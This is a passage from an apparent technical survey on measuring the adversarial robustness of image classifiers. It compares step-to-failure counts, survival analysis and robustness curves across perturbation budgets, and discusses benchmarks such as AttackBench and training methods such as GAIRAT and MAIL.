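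An attacker who knows about the detector can raise the step count by pushing a picture well past the boundary, but this requires a larger perturbation. The C&W attack has a confidence setting for this purpose. On MNIST, flipping a picture back took about 1 iteration at a confidence of 0 and 43 at a confidence of 8, while the average L2 size of the perturbation grew from 1.71 to 2.53.

Evading the step counter takes extra distortion, and Zhao and colleagues used this in two combined defences. On MNIST, they added an autoencoder, a network that flags heavily distorted pictures. About 3% of attacks got past the step counter at a confidence setting of 20, and about 21% got past the autoencoder at a setting of 0, but none got past both. On CIFAR-10, they put the step counter in front of an adversarially trained network and limited the L2 change to 1.6. At a confidence setting of 0, the attack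 succeeded on 72% of inputs without the counter and on none with it. With the counter, it succeeded on no more than 3% at any setting they tried.

These tests leave out the most dangerous attack, which adds the detector's step count to the attacker's loss. Zhao and colleagues dismissed it as infeasible because the count has no gradient. But attackers have beaten other defences that lack usable gradients by substituting approximate ones, a technique that Dong and colleagues include in their white-box tests. The C&W attack was also not set up to evade the autoencoder. The detection results for ordinary attacks are good evidence that step counts reflect an input's distance from the boundary, but the near-zero success rates for informed attackers are much less reliable.

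The detector's task is also easier than comparing defences. The detector compares inputs on one network, under one attack with fixed settings, so any difference in step counts must come from the inputs.

### Survivors as censored data

Comparing whole networks requires a way to handle the inputs that survive the attack, because their steps to failure are unknown. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They call such observations censored, and survival analysis lets them use the fact that these patients lived at least until the trial ended.

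Let T be an input's steps to failure. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T exceeds t, and the hazard h(t) is the probability that an input fails at step t, given that it has not failed before. An input survives t steps by surviving each one in turn, so:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

In the earlier example, seven of the nine clean-correct inputs failed, at steps 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 9, and two survived through step 20. The hazard is 2/9 at step 1, 1/7 at step 2, 2/6 at step 3, 1/4 at step 5, 1/3 at step 9, and zero at every other step. Multiplying the chances of survival at each step gives 7/9 × 6/7 × 4/6 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 2/9, which is one minus the attack success rate of 7/9. When every input gets the same number of steps, the survival function is one minus the success-rate curve, so it adds no information.

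The method becomes useful when attacks stop at different points. Suppose the tester had stopped attacking one survivor after step 6. Only two inputs would then be at risk at step 9, so the hazard there would be 1/2 and the estimate of S(20) would be 1/6. Dropping that input would give 1/8, and counting it as having survived all 20 steps would give 2/9. The calculation uses the six observed steps and requires no assumption specific to that input about what would have happened afterwards.

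Survival analysis can also estimate how properties of the network or the attack change the time to failure. An accelerated failure time model assumes that each property stretches or compresses a common survival curve S₀:

S(t) = S₀(t/φ),  φ = exp(θ₁x₁ + … + θₚxₚ)

The x values are properties such as the number of layers or the size of the budget, and fitting the model estimates the weights θ. If φ = 2 for some network, it has the same chance of surviving 20 steps as the baseline has of surviving 10, and its median doubles. The usual choices for S₀, such as the Weibull curve exp(−(λt)^(1/σ)), fall to zero as t grows, which implies that every input fails eventually. This is reasonable for patients and machine parts, but an input with no adversarial example within the budget will never fail. Extrapolating such a model beyond the last observed step would overstate the eventual success rate on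 a network that has many of these inputs.

### Survival measured in seconds

In *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) applied these models to ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, with depths from 18 to 152 layers. They ran six attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 100 images per attack and at most ten iterations for the iterative attacks. They also tested four defences that alter the input or output, for example by adding noise or withholding low-confidence predictions.

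Their T is a time in seconds, which they calculated by timing a whole batch and dividing by the number of pictures, so they have no separate time for each picture. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, defines time to failure as total attack time divided by the number of failures. If an attack on 100 pictures takes ten seconds and changes the labels of 50, the time to failure is 0.2 seconds, whether those labels changed on the first iteration or the tenth. The measure therefore mixes the success rate with the speed of the computation, and it can't show when during the attack a picture's label changed.

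The best-fitting model predicted survival times well, with a concordance of 0.92 on held-out data, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Deeper networks survived longer, but Meyers and colleagues attribute the gain more to inference time, the time the network takes to label a picture, than to real robustness. This is expected, because an attack consists largely of running the network repeatedly, so its duration is roughly the number of steps times the seconds per step. A network that takes twice as long per step survives twice as long in seconds even if it fails at the same step. Inference time was also one of the model's inputs, so this link must account for some of the model's predictive success.

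In a follow-up, *Survival of the Cheapest*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) trained and attacked networks on three models of graphics processor, using only FGSM. Inference time predicted survival about as strongly as the size of the perturbation did. Survival times were about 20% longer on the cheapest processor, Nvidia's L4, than on the V100, although accuracy under attack hardly differed between them. FGSM takes one step, so steps to failure is 1 for every input it flips on any processor, and the extra 20% can't be resistance in Dong and colleagues' sense.

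These studies show that survival models can be fitted to attack data, but they provide little evidence on whether steps to failure distinguish good defences from bad ones. They left out adversarial training because of its running time, so they did not test the method on the defence that held up best in Dong and colleagues' comparison.

### Three networks attacked step by step

Durgule recorded the step at which each input failed, which the survival studies did not. The data are from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The three networks share one design, with two convolutional layers and a final layer that produces the scores. One was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially with PGD-20, at max-norm budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversarial training gave equal weight to clean and attacked pictures.

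For each network, Durgule ran PGD-20 from a single random start on 3,000 inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack, with a step size of a quarter of the budget. The robust accuracies come from a separate test on all 10,000 test images with three restarts. The success rates below are derived from those accuracies.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 | Success rate, ε = 0.1 | Success rate, ε = 0.2 |
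|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% | 15.2% | 90.3% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% | 10.9% | 19.2% |

Durgule compared steps to failure with two other measures of the attack's path, the average loss and the similarity of successive gradients. At the last step, the average loss was 0.388 for one adversarially trained network and 0.440 for the other, a difference of about 12.5%. Gradient similarity was measured on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, so the more robust network had less stable gradients.

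Durgule reports that steps to failure separated the networks best. The ordinary network almost always failed at the first update. The network trained at 0.1 had some early failures and some after many steps, and the one trained at 0.2 had the spike described earlier of survivors at the last step. Durgule concludes that failure timing reflects robustness more directly than the loss or the gradients do, but should supplement robust accuracy rather than replace it.

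The comparison favours step counts less than it appears to, because it mixes two budgets. The loss curves and the failure steps come from attacks at ε = 0.1. Durgule faults the loss curves for looking alike despite a gap of almost 60 points in robust accuracy, but that gap is at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the two networks score 72.98% and 75.26%, so the similar loss curves fairly reflect their performance at that budget.

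The spike also gives the same information as the success rate, because it counts the inputs that survive the attack. Based on the success rates in the table, about 2,550 of the 3,000 inputs should survive on the network trained at 0.1, and about 2,670 on the one trained at 0.2. A single random start would leave slightly more survivors on both. The two histograms should therefore have spikes of nearly the same height at the last step, yet Durgule describes one only for the second network and gives no counts. The description would better fit an attack at ε = 0.2, which succeeds on nine-tenths of the inputs for the first network and a fifth for the second.

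Only the timing of the actual failures could add information, and there were roughly 450 of these on one network and 330 on the other. Durgule does not report their distribution separately from the survivors. A fair test would compare networks with equal success rates at the same budget and check whether the flipped inputs failed at different steps. The ordinary network comes closer to showing what timing can add, because the attack's success rate is 100% at both budgets and the immediate failures show that it had far more steps than it needed.

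### When an attacker can't afford more steps

The main objection to this view is that a white-box attacker can run the attack for longer, even if one defence lasts ten times as many steps as another. In the tests by Al-Najjar and Jelasity described earlier, targeted Auto-PGD took about a second per picture on one graphics processor, even though it ran separately against each target class. Going from 10 steps to 100 would take a small fraction of that time. Meyers reports that attackers could spend pennies to break networks that cost several dollars to train.

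Meyers and colleagues compare robustness with cryptography, where a cipher is considered broken if an attack on it takes a feasible amount of time. This comparison counts against the resistance argument, because lengthening a cipher's key can make an attack too long for any computer to finish, whereas a defence that lasts ten times as many steps only multiplies the attacker's work by ten. If the attacker has full access and no deadline, I would not count the difference between 10 and 100 steps as protection.

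The difference matters only to attackers who work under a limit.

The clearest limit is on queries. An attacker without a copy of the network has to send it pictures and study the scores that come back, and the operator can charge for queries, cap them or notice an unusual number. Dong and colleagues allowed such attacks 20,000 queries per picture. One of them, NES, estimates the gradient by comparing the network's scores on 100 pairs of slightly altered pictures. Each step uses about 200 queries, so the cap allows roughly 100 steps. A defence that takes ten times as many steps to break may well hold until the attacker runs out of queries.

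Step counts from a white-box attack are a poor guide to which defence will best resist an attacker with limited queries. RSE, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions, kept 79.7% accuracy against NES, a query attack, compared with 65.5% for PGD-AT and 66.7% for TRADES. Against BIM, a white-box attack, RSE kept only 23.5%, far less than the other two. Dong and colleagues explain that the random predictions make NES's gradient estimates useless. NATTACK, a query attack that doesn't estimate gradients, cut RSE's accuracy to 48.6% under the same query limit. A tester concerned about query limits should therefore count queries and try more than one query attack.

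Time can also limit an attacker. Someone who has to alter live video at 30 frames a second has about 33 milliseconds for each frame, even with a copy of the network. A slower network allows fewer steps in that time, so it is harder to attack, and the seconds that Meyers and colleagues measured are the right unit for this attacker. A faster processor would let the attacker fit in more steps.

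## The view that the budget should vary

Success rates and step counts both depend on the budget the tester picked. RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, but an attacker might use 6/255 or 12/255. Researchers who hold the third view want robust accuracy measured over a range of budgets. They argue that two defences can swap ranks when ε changes, and that a pass or fail at one ε doesn't show how close each input came to failing. For example, an image that fails only at 8.1/255 and one that fails only at 30/255 both pass at 8/255.

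Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 robustness papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, and only five studied budgets extensively.

### Defences that swap ranks

Risse and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks that had the same small architecture but were trained differently. They attacked each network with PGD in the max norm. The robust accuracies here are one minus the errors they reported. "Robust-loss training" below means training that minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

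| Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust-loss training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% |

Adversarial training leads robust-loss training by 5 points at 1/255 and trails it by 11 points at 4/255. Papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use budgets in this range, so two researchers could both follow normal practice and reach opposite conclusions about which method is better.

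Risse and colleagues also prove that testing a few more budgets can't rule out such reversals in general. For any two finite sets of budgets that don't overlap, they construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. They place the data points on a line, spaced so that increasing the budget lowers the robust accuracy of first one classifier and then the other. Real data may not look like this, so the proof doesn't show how often reversals happen in practice.

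The ranking of larger networks can also change with the perturbation budget. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, ran AutoAttack on two versions of ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier. At a budget of 4/255, the version trained at 16/255 kept 41.0% robust accuracy, and the version trained at 4/255 kept 46.7%. At 8/255, the version trained at 16/255 was more robust. Liu and colleagues also attribute a dispute over transformers to the choice of budget. One group had found them more robust than convolutional networks, and another had found no difference.

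### The robustness curve

Let d(x) be the minimum perturbation of input x, with d(x) = 0 if the classifier mislabels x before any attack. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the fraction of inputs whose minimum perturbation is larger than ε:

ρ(ε) = (1/N) · Σ 1( d(xᵢ) > ε )

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed reporting this whole function, or equivalently the error 1 − ρ(ε), instead of a single point on it.

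Sorting the inputs by minimum perturbation gives the curve. Suppose ten inputs have minimum perturbations of 0, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7.5, 8.5, 12 and 20 pixel levels. The curve starts at the clean accuracy of 9/10 and drops by 1/10 at each later value. Accuracy is 6/10 for a budget of four levels, 3/10 for eight and 1/10 for sixteen. A test at eight levels gives only the 3/10 figure and does not distinguish the input at 8.5 from the one at 20.

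Two curves cross when one network has the higher clean accuracy but loses accuracy faster as the budget grows. The two ResNet-152 networks fit this pattern. The one that led at 4/255 also had the higher clean accuracy, 72.4% against 67.0%.

### Finding the minimum perturbation

PGD searches for any failure within a given region, so its result gives little information about the smallest change that would have worked. A minimum-norm attack also searches over the region's size. Pintor, Roli and colleagues describe one called FMN in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021). It starts from the original picture with ε = 0 and tries to push the margin below zero.

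Each iteration first adjusts ε, according to what the attack has found so far:

- If it has found no adversarial example yet, it estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the margin as linear. In the max norm, the remaining distance is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute gradient entries. A margin of 3 and a sum of 120 give 0.025, or about 6.4 pixel levels.
- If it has found one before but the current picture is correctly classified, it increases ε by a small percentage.
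- If the classifier mislabels the current picture, it reduces ε by that percentage, or to the size of the smallest successful change so far if that is lower.

The attack then moves the picture in the direction that lowers the margin, projects it back into the region of size ε, and clips invalid pixel values. Both the percentage and the step size shrink over the run, so the picture crosses back and forth over the boundary in smaller and smaller steps. The attack returns the smallest change that worked.

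FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, instead treats the decision boundary as flat near the current picture and steps towards it with a bias towards the original. After each success, it moves the picture a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there (*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*).

One run of either attack estimates d(x), and so also estimates whether that input can be misclassified at any given budget. The estimate is never below the true value. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, FMN needed about 22 queries to come within 10% of its final estimate. The median minimum perturbation it found over 1,000 pictures was 0.032, or 8.2 levels. AutoAttack reduces that network's accuracy to 44% at eight levels on the full test set, so the true median should be below eight.

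A fixed-budget attack can also produce the curve, by binary search on ε for each input. Suppose PGD changes the classifier's label for an image at a budget of eight levels, fails at four, succeeds at six and fails at five. After these four runs, the estimated minimum perturbation is between five and six levels. Liu and colleagues built their curves this way. If the attack misses an adversarial example that exists at four levels, the search never looks below four and overestimates the minimum.

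### AttackBench

A weak attack makes the whole curve too high, so people who want curves need to know which attacks find the smallest changes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, AAAI 2025) is the comparison of 102 attacks mentioned earlier. The 102 are implementations of 20 different attacks, because several software libraries contain their own version of the same attack. They were tested on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each was limited to 2,000 queries per picture, with each forward or backward pass counted as one query, which allows about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. For fixed-budget attacks, the search over ε had to fit within the same limit.

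For each picture, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest successful change that any attack had found. Together these give the lowest known curve for the network. An attack's optimality score compares its own curve with that one:

optimality = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ(0) is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the lowest known curve reaches zero, A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the lowest known curve. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 20 levels, so their product is 18. If A* is 6 and A is 7.2, the score is (18 − 7.2)/(18 − 6), or 90%. An attack that finds no adversarial examples up to ε₀ scores zero.

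These attacks had the highest average scores. The L0 norm counts how many values change, and the L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| Max norm | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2% |

σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks, but Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack and still came first in the max norm. Even BIM scored 94.6% there on CIFAR-10 once it could search over budgets, while FGSM scored 62.9%. Testers can therefore draw good max-norm curves with attacks they already use, at the price of more runs.

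The worst max-norm result was 32.0%, for one library's version of a boundary-following attack called BB. It flipped only 42.9% of pictures with no limit on the size of the change. An attacker with no limit can always flip the label, so any rate below 100% shows that the attack is faulty, a check that testing only at 8/255 does not provide.

The gap between libraries also appeared on ImageNet. In the max norm, Auto-PGD scored 39.1% in its original code, which used the cross-entropy loss, and 97% in the AdvLib library, which used the DLR loss.

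### Adversarial Frontiers

None of the attacks in AttackBench reached 100%, which suggests combining them. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) builds combinations from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and a new minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. The procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the block of queries that raises average optimality most per query, until it has used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture. The researchers chose the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 pictures per network. Of the 30 networks, 20 were for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet.

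They compared the result with AutoAttack, which they ran at ten budgets per network to approximate its curve. With 12,000 queries, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 test networks in L1, 12 in L2 and 10 in the max norm. But at RobustBench's max-norm budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average.

Their evidence against a single ε comes from re-ranking the networks at each budget. In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places across the range of budgets. In the max norm, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places. These counts overstate the problem somewhat, because a change of place can reflect a tiny difference in accuracy, especially at large budgets, where many networks have accuracy near zero.

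A fairer test is whether networks rank the same at the usual budget as they do over the whole curve. Scionis and colleagues score each network by the area under its curve, as a percentage of the area for an imaginary network that resists attacks on each image as well as the best network in the pool does. The ranking by these scores only partly matches the ranking by robust accuracy at the reference budget.

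For CIFAR-10 in the max norm, ranking networks at the reference budget and ranking them by area under the curve give nearly the same order. Apart from three networks that tie at zero, none moves more than two places. The largest change is for a network that is third at 8/255, with 66.7% against 67.9% and 67.8% for the top two, but first by area, so it must be ahead of both at some other budget. In L2, however, a network trained against L1 attacks is 14th at the reference budget of 0.5 and third by area.

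Some pairs look alike at the reference budget and differ widely elsewhere. The labels below are the study's own.

| Max-norm test | Network | Robust accuracy at the reference budget | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | I3 | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | I9 | 54.0% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | I2 | 46.1% | 65.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | I1 | 45.3% | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | C16 | 0.0% | 13.5% |
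| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | C14 | 0.0% | 1.3% |

I3 beats I9 by one image in 1,000 at a budget of 4/255, but I9 is much more robust over the full range of budgets. C16 and C14 both fail completely at 8/255, though C16 withstands small perturbations that break C14.

The area score doesn't require choosing one budget, but it weights all budgets equally up to the one at which every network in the pool fails on every picture. Some of those budgets may be larger than any attacker would use. Scionis and colleagues note that the area also doesn't show where along the curve a defence is strong, that the scores depend on which networks are in the pool, and that their gradient-based attacks aren't a fair test of defences that mask gradients.

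### The case for fixing the budget

Defenders of a single ε reply that a precise claim needs one. Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on networks including six whose creators had each claimed a robust accuracy at one stated budget, such as 89.6% at 0.3 on MNIST. Anyone can check such a claim, and leaderboards can rank networks by it. If two networks' curves of robust accuracy against budget cross, there is no agreed winner until someone decides which budgets matter, which again means choosing a threat model.

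They also point out that researchers train a defence for a particular budget. It seems unfair to mark down the ResNet-152 trained at 16/255 for coming second at 4/255, or Durgule's network, trained at 0.1, for falling from 72.98% at that budget to 8.35% at 0.2.

Testing only at the training budget can also mislead. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks trained at 0.1 change slope at about 0.1. They read this as a possible sign of overfitting, in which training moves the boundary only just past the tested distance. A test at 0.1 alone would not reveal this. The training budget can also change which method looks better. *SORA* (2026) retrained several fast versions of adversarial training at each budget and measured accuracy under PGD-10. With training at 8/255, MultiGrad reached 43.33% and ATAS 41.91%. With training at 16/255, MultiGrad fell to 0.00%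 and ATAS to 8.86%, though ATAS's results varied widely between runs.

They add that a large ε may change what the picture shows, which is why testers set a limit. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read paper ballots, found that changes of up to 8/255 were imperceptible and large ones were noticeable. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest max-norm distance between pictures from different classes. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a collection of German traffic signs. If two signs are 0.07 apart, a budget of 0.035, or about nine pixel levels, lets an attacker turn both into the same picture halfway between them, and no classifier can label that picture correctly for both. The corresponding limit for CIFAR-10 is about 34 levels.

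This argument limits how large a budget the curve should include. It gives no reason to prefer 8/255 to smaller budgets, and on CIFAR-10 it also allows budgets above 8/255.

### When one budget is enough

One budget is enough to rank two defences if their curves don't cross anywhere in the plausible range. To show this, a tester must draw both curves with strong attacks and check that the gap exceeds the sampling error throughout that range. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error of a robust accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 points, so the one-picture gap between I3 and I9 is too small to rank them. Liu and colleagues found nearly parallel curves when they varied the training settings of large ImageNet networks, such as data augmentation and weight decay. For such comparisons, a test at 4/255 gives the same order as the full curve.

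Flat curves need more careful interpretation. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, found that average white-box success rates on convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% as the budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255. The rates barely changed mainly because nearly every input had already failed at 2/255. Any differences between such networks would show up at smaller budgets.

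For a leaderboard, it would be useful to know how well the ranking at the reference budget predicts the rankings at other plausible budgets. The results of Scionis and colleagues suggest that it predicts them well for CIFAR-10 in the max norm but poorly in L2, so testers would have to check each norm and dataset separately.

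## Whether a step count describes the defence or the attack

An input's minimum perturbation depends only on the input, the classifier and the norm. Its steps to failure also depend on the attack, so anyone who compares defences by step count has to know how much of the difference comes from the defences. We can calculate this exactly for a linear classifier.

### The linear case

Suppose a classifier has two classes and its margin is a linear function of the input, w·x + b. Let m be the margin on the original input and ‖w‖₁ the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so every PGD step moves each value by α in the same direction, against the sign of its weight. Together these moves lower the margin by α‖w‖₁. If the attack starts at the original input and no value reaches the end of the pixel scale, the margin after t steps is:

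m − min(tα, ε) · ‖w‖₁

The minimum is there because projection stops every value at a distance of ε. If ε‖w‖₁ is no larger than m, the attack never succeeds. If it is larger, the attack first succeeds at step:

⌊m / (α‖w‖₁)⌋ + 1

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Projection may shorten the last move, but the count never exceeds ε/α rounded up, which is the step at which the attack reaches the edge of the budget.

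For example, let ‖w‖₁ be 6 and m be 0.27.

| Budget ε | Step size α | Margin after each step | Steps to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.15, 0.03, −0.09 | 3 |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.21, 0.15, 0.09, 0.03, −0.03 | 5 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 (FGSM) | −0.09 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.15, 0.03, 0.03, … | Never fails |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.21, 0.15, 0.09, 0.03, 0.03, … | Never fails |
| 0.04 | 0.04 (FGSM) | 0.03 | Never fails |

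The label changes once the input has moved more than the minimum perturbation, m/‖w‖₁ = 0.045. The step count is this distance divided by the step size α, rounded up. Three steps of 0.02 place the distance between 0.04 and 0.06, and five steps of 0.01 place it between 0.04 and 0.05. So for a linear classifier the step count does describe the defence, but only as a coarse measure of a distance that the tester could report directly.

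A random start changes the count even here. Suppose the weights are spread evenly over thousands of input values. The random start moves about half of these values in the direction that helps the attack and half in the other, so the margin hardly changes. But the values that start near the budget's limit in the helpful direction soon reach it and can move no further, so later steps lower the margin by less. With a budget of 0.06 and a step size of 0.01, the count rises from 5 to 6 or 7.

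### What curvature changes

In a real network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so equal steps no longer lower the margin by equal amounts. Only the upper bound from the linear result still holds. An attack that starts at the original picture can't move any value by more than κα in κ steps, so if the label has changed by then, the minimum perturbation is at most κα, whatever the shape of the boundary.

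Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255. The median number of steps to failure was three. An image that is misclassified at step 3 of this attack has a minimum perturbation of 3/255 or less.

A high step count doesn't show that the boundary is far away. Doldo and colleagues report that some images need thousands of steps. With steps of 1/255 and a budget of 4/255, an image whose gradient signs never changed would reach the edge of the allowed region at step 4 and stay there. If an image first fails at step 5 or later, some signs must have changed, and the attack used the extra steps to move around inside the region. Multiplying such a count by the step size α gives the length of the attack's path, which can be many times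 the distance to the boundary.

Ordinary PGD has a fixed step size and no momentum, so each image depends only on the one before it, and an attack that returns to an earlier image will loop forever. Doldo and colleagues often saw this on images that withstood the attack. In the simplest loop, the image alternates between two points on the edge of the allowed region. Loops of four or more steps were much more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet.

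Survival analysis treats inputs that survive the attack as ones that might have failed with more steps, but an input on which the attack loops will never fail under the same attack. A different step size might still cause a misclassification, so an infinite step count doesn't prove that there are no adversarial examples within the perturbation budget.

The same reasoning applies to the counts Durgule recorded on Fashion-MNIST. The step size was a quarter of the budget and the start was random, so a pixel value needs at most eight steps to cross its whole range. If the gradient signs stayed the same, every failure would come by step 8 of the 20. Any later failure depends on how the path turned. A linear classifier would have a gradient similarity of 1 at every step, so a count is safer to read as a distance for the network trained at 0.1, whose gradients were more stable, than for the one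 trained at 0.2.

Gradient masking breaks the link altogether, because the attack may never flip an input that lies very close to the boundary.

### A training method built on step counts

The most thorough test of step counts as distances came from a defence, the GAIRAT training method in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*. GAIRAT treats κ × α as a picture's distance from the boundary and gives more weight to pictures with a low κ.

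Zhang and colleagues wanted to fix a problem with ordinary adversarial training, which gives every attacked picture equal weight. As training goes on, the network correctly classifies more and more pictures even after all the attack's steps. They argue that these safe pictures dominate the loss, and the network learns too little from the few it still gets wrong.

For each training picture, the procedure sets κ to zero and runs K rounds of PGD. A round has two parts:

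1. If the network labels the current picture correctly, κ goes up by one.
2. The attack takes one step, followed by projection.

A picture that the network already mislabels usually ends with κ = 0, and a survivor gets κ = K. The weight is then:

ω = (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and λ is a constant that shifts the curve. These are the weights for K = 10 and λ = 0, before the method rescales them to add up to one within each batch:

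| κ | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.99995 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

The method multiplies each picture's loss after the last step by a weight that depends on when the picture fails. A picture that fails at step 3 gets about 55 times the weight of one that fails at step 7. The method keeps all weights equal at first, because distances mean little until the network has learned something.

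The procedure computes κ by counting the rounds that begin with a correct label. κ equals the first failing step only if the network never labels the picture correctly again after that step. Suppose the network mislabels a picture after step 2, labels it correctly after step 3, and mislabels it from step 4 onwards. Rounds 1, 2 and 4 begin with a correct label, so κ is 3, although the attack first succeeded at step 2. A variant of the method that stops at the first failure avoids this mismatch.

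A larger problem is the range of the counts. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.031, a step size of 0.007 and ten steps. From a clean start, a value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit of the budget at step 5. For an example that survives all ten steps, κ × α is 0.07, more than twice the largest change allowed. Counts from 6 to 10 therefore can't be distances within the budget, yet the weight falls from 0.12 to 0.00005 over that range.

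Their evidence for the link with distance is a set of plots of CIFAR-10 training pictures, coloured by κ. Pictures with low counts tend to lie near the border between two classes. But the plots show the network's ten output scores compressed into two dimensions, so they support a link between κ and the margin, which differs from the distance in pixel values.

GAIRAT looked successful under PGD. At the end of training, a large CIFAR-10 network had 53.76% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training, though its clean accuracy was about one point lower. Zhang and colleagues also ran PGD for 10 to 100 steps and found that the results had converged. In an appendix, they report that the accuracy of smaller networks fell to around 40% under the C&W attack. They attribute this to a mismatch between that attack and the PGD used in training.

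*Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, a 2023 paper on training across many devices, used the same count to weight its training images.

### Counts that depend on the path

In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues (2021) objected that κ takes only a few whole-number values and depends on the path of the attack.

The picture described earlier, which survived 50 steps of PGD but fell to another attack at about step 15, illustrates the second problem. GAIRAT would treat it as one of the safest pictures in the set. The successful attack kept most of its previous direction at each step. It also tried a range of step sizes, from 4/255 to 6/255 during the first 15 steps, and used the one that raised the loss most. The example shows that the count of 50 depended on the attack and was not a property of the picture. It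 doesn't show that the successful attack was faster, because its steps were longer than ordinary ones and took more computation.

The first problem is worst at the highest step counts. With a limit of ten steps, the group with κ = 10 contained both safe pictures and some that were easy to attack. Wang and colleagues also found little difference in margin between pictures with counts of 7 and 9. This fits the linear calculation, because with their budget of 8/255 and step size of 2/255, an attack can get from the original picture to the edge of the budget in four steps.

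They replaced κ with a probabilistic margin, which is the margin computed from the class probabilities instead of the scores:

PM = p(y) − max over j ≠ y of p(j)

If the network gives the true class a probability of 60% and its closest rival 30%, PM is 0.3. The tester can compute PM on the original picture or the attacked one. The new method, MAIL, gives more weight to pictures with a low PM. Wang and colleagues call PM path-independent, which is true for a fixed end point. But when MAIL uses the attacked picture, as it does in their main experiments, a different attack can reach a different end point and give a different PM.

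They trained the same type of network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with each method. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT (weights from κ) | 83.22% | 54.81% | 39.86% | 33.35% |
| MAIL (weights from PM) | 84.52% | 55.25% | 48.88% | 44.22% |
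| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 52.30% | 48.10% |
| TRADES with MAIL | 81.84% | 53.68% | 52.89% | 50.60% |

GAIRAT gained six points under PGD but lost more than eleven under AutoAttack. Weighting by margin instead of the step count κ, as MAIL does, removed nearly all of that loss, which is good evidence that κ was a poor choice of weight. But MAIL still did no better than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack. Weighting by margin helped only when combined with TRADES, where it added 2.5 points. Weighting by κ also lowered the TRADES score, to 44.40%.

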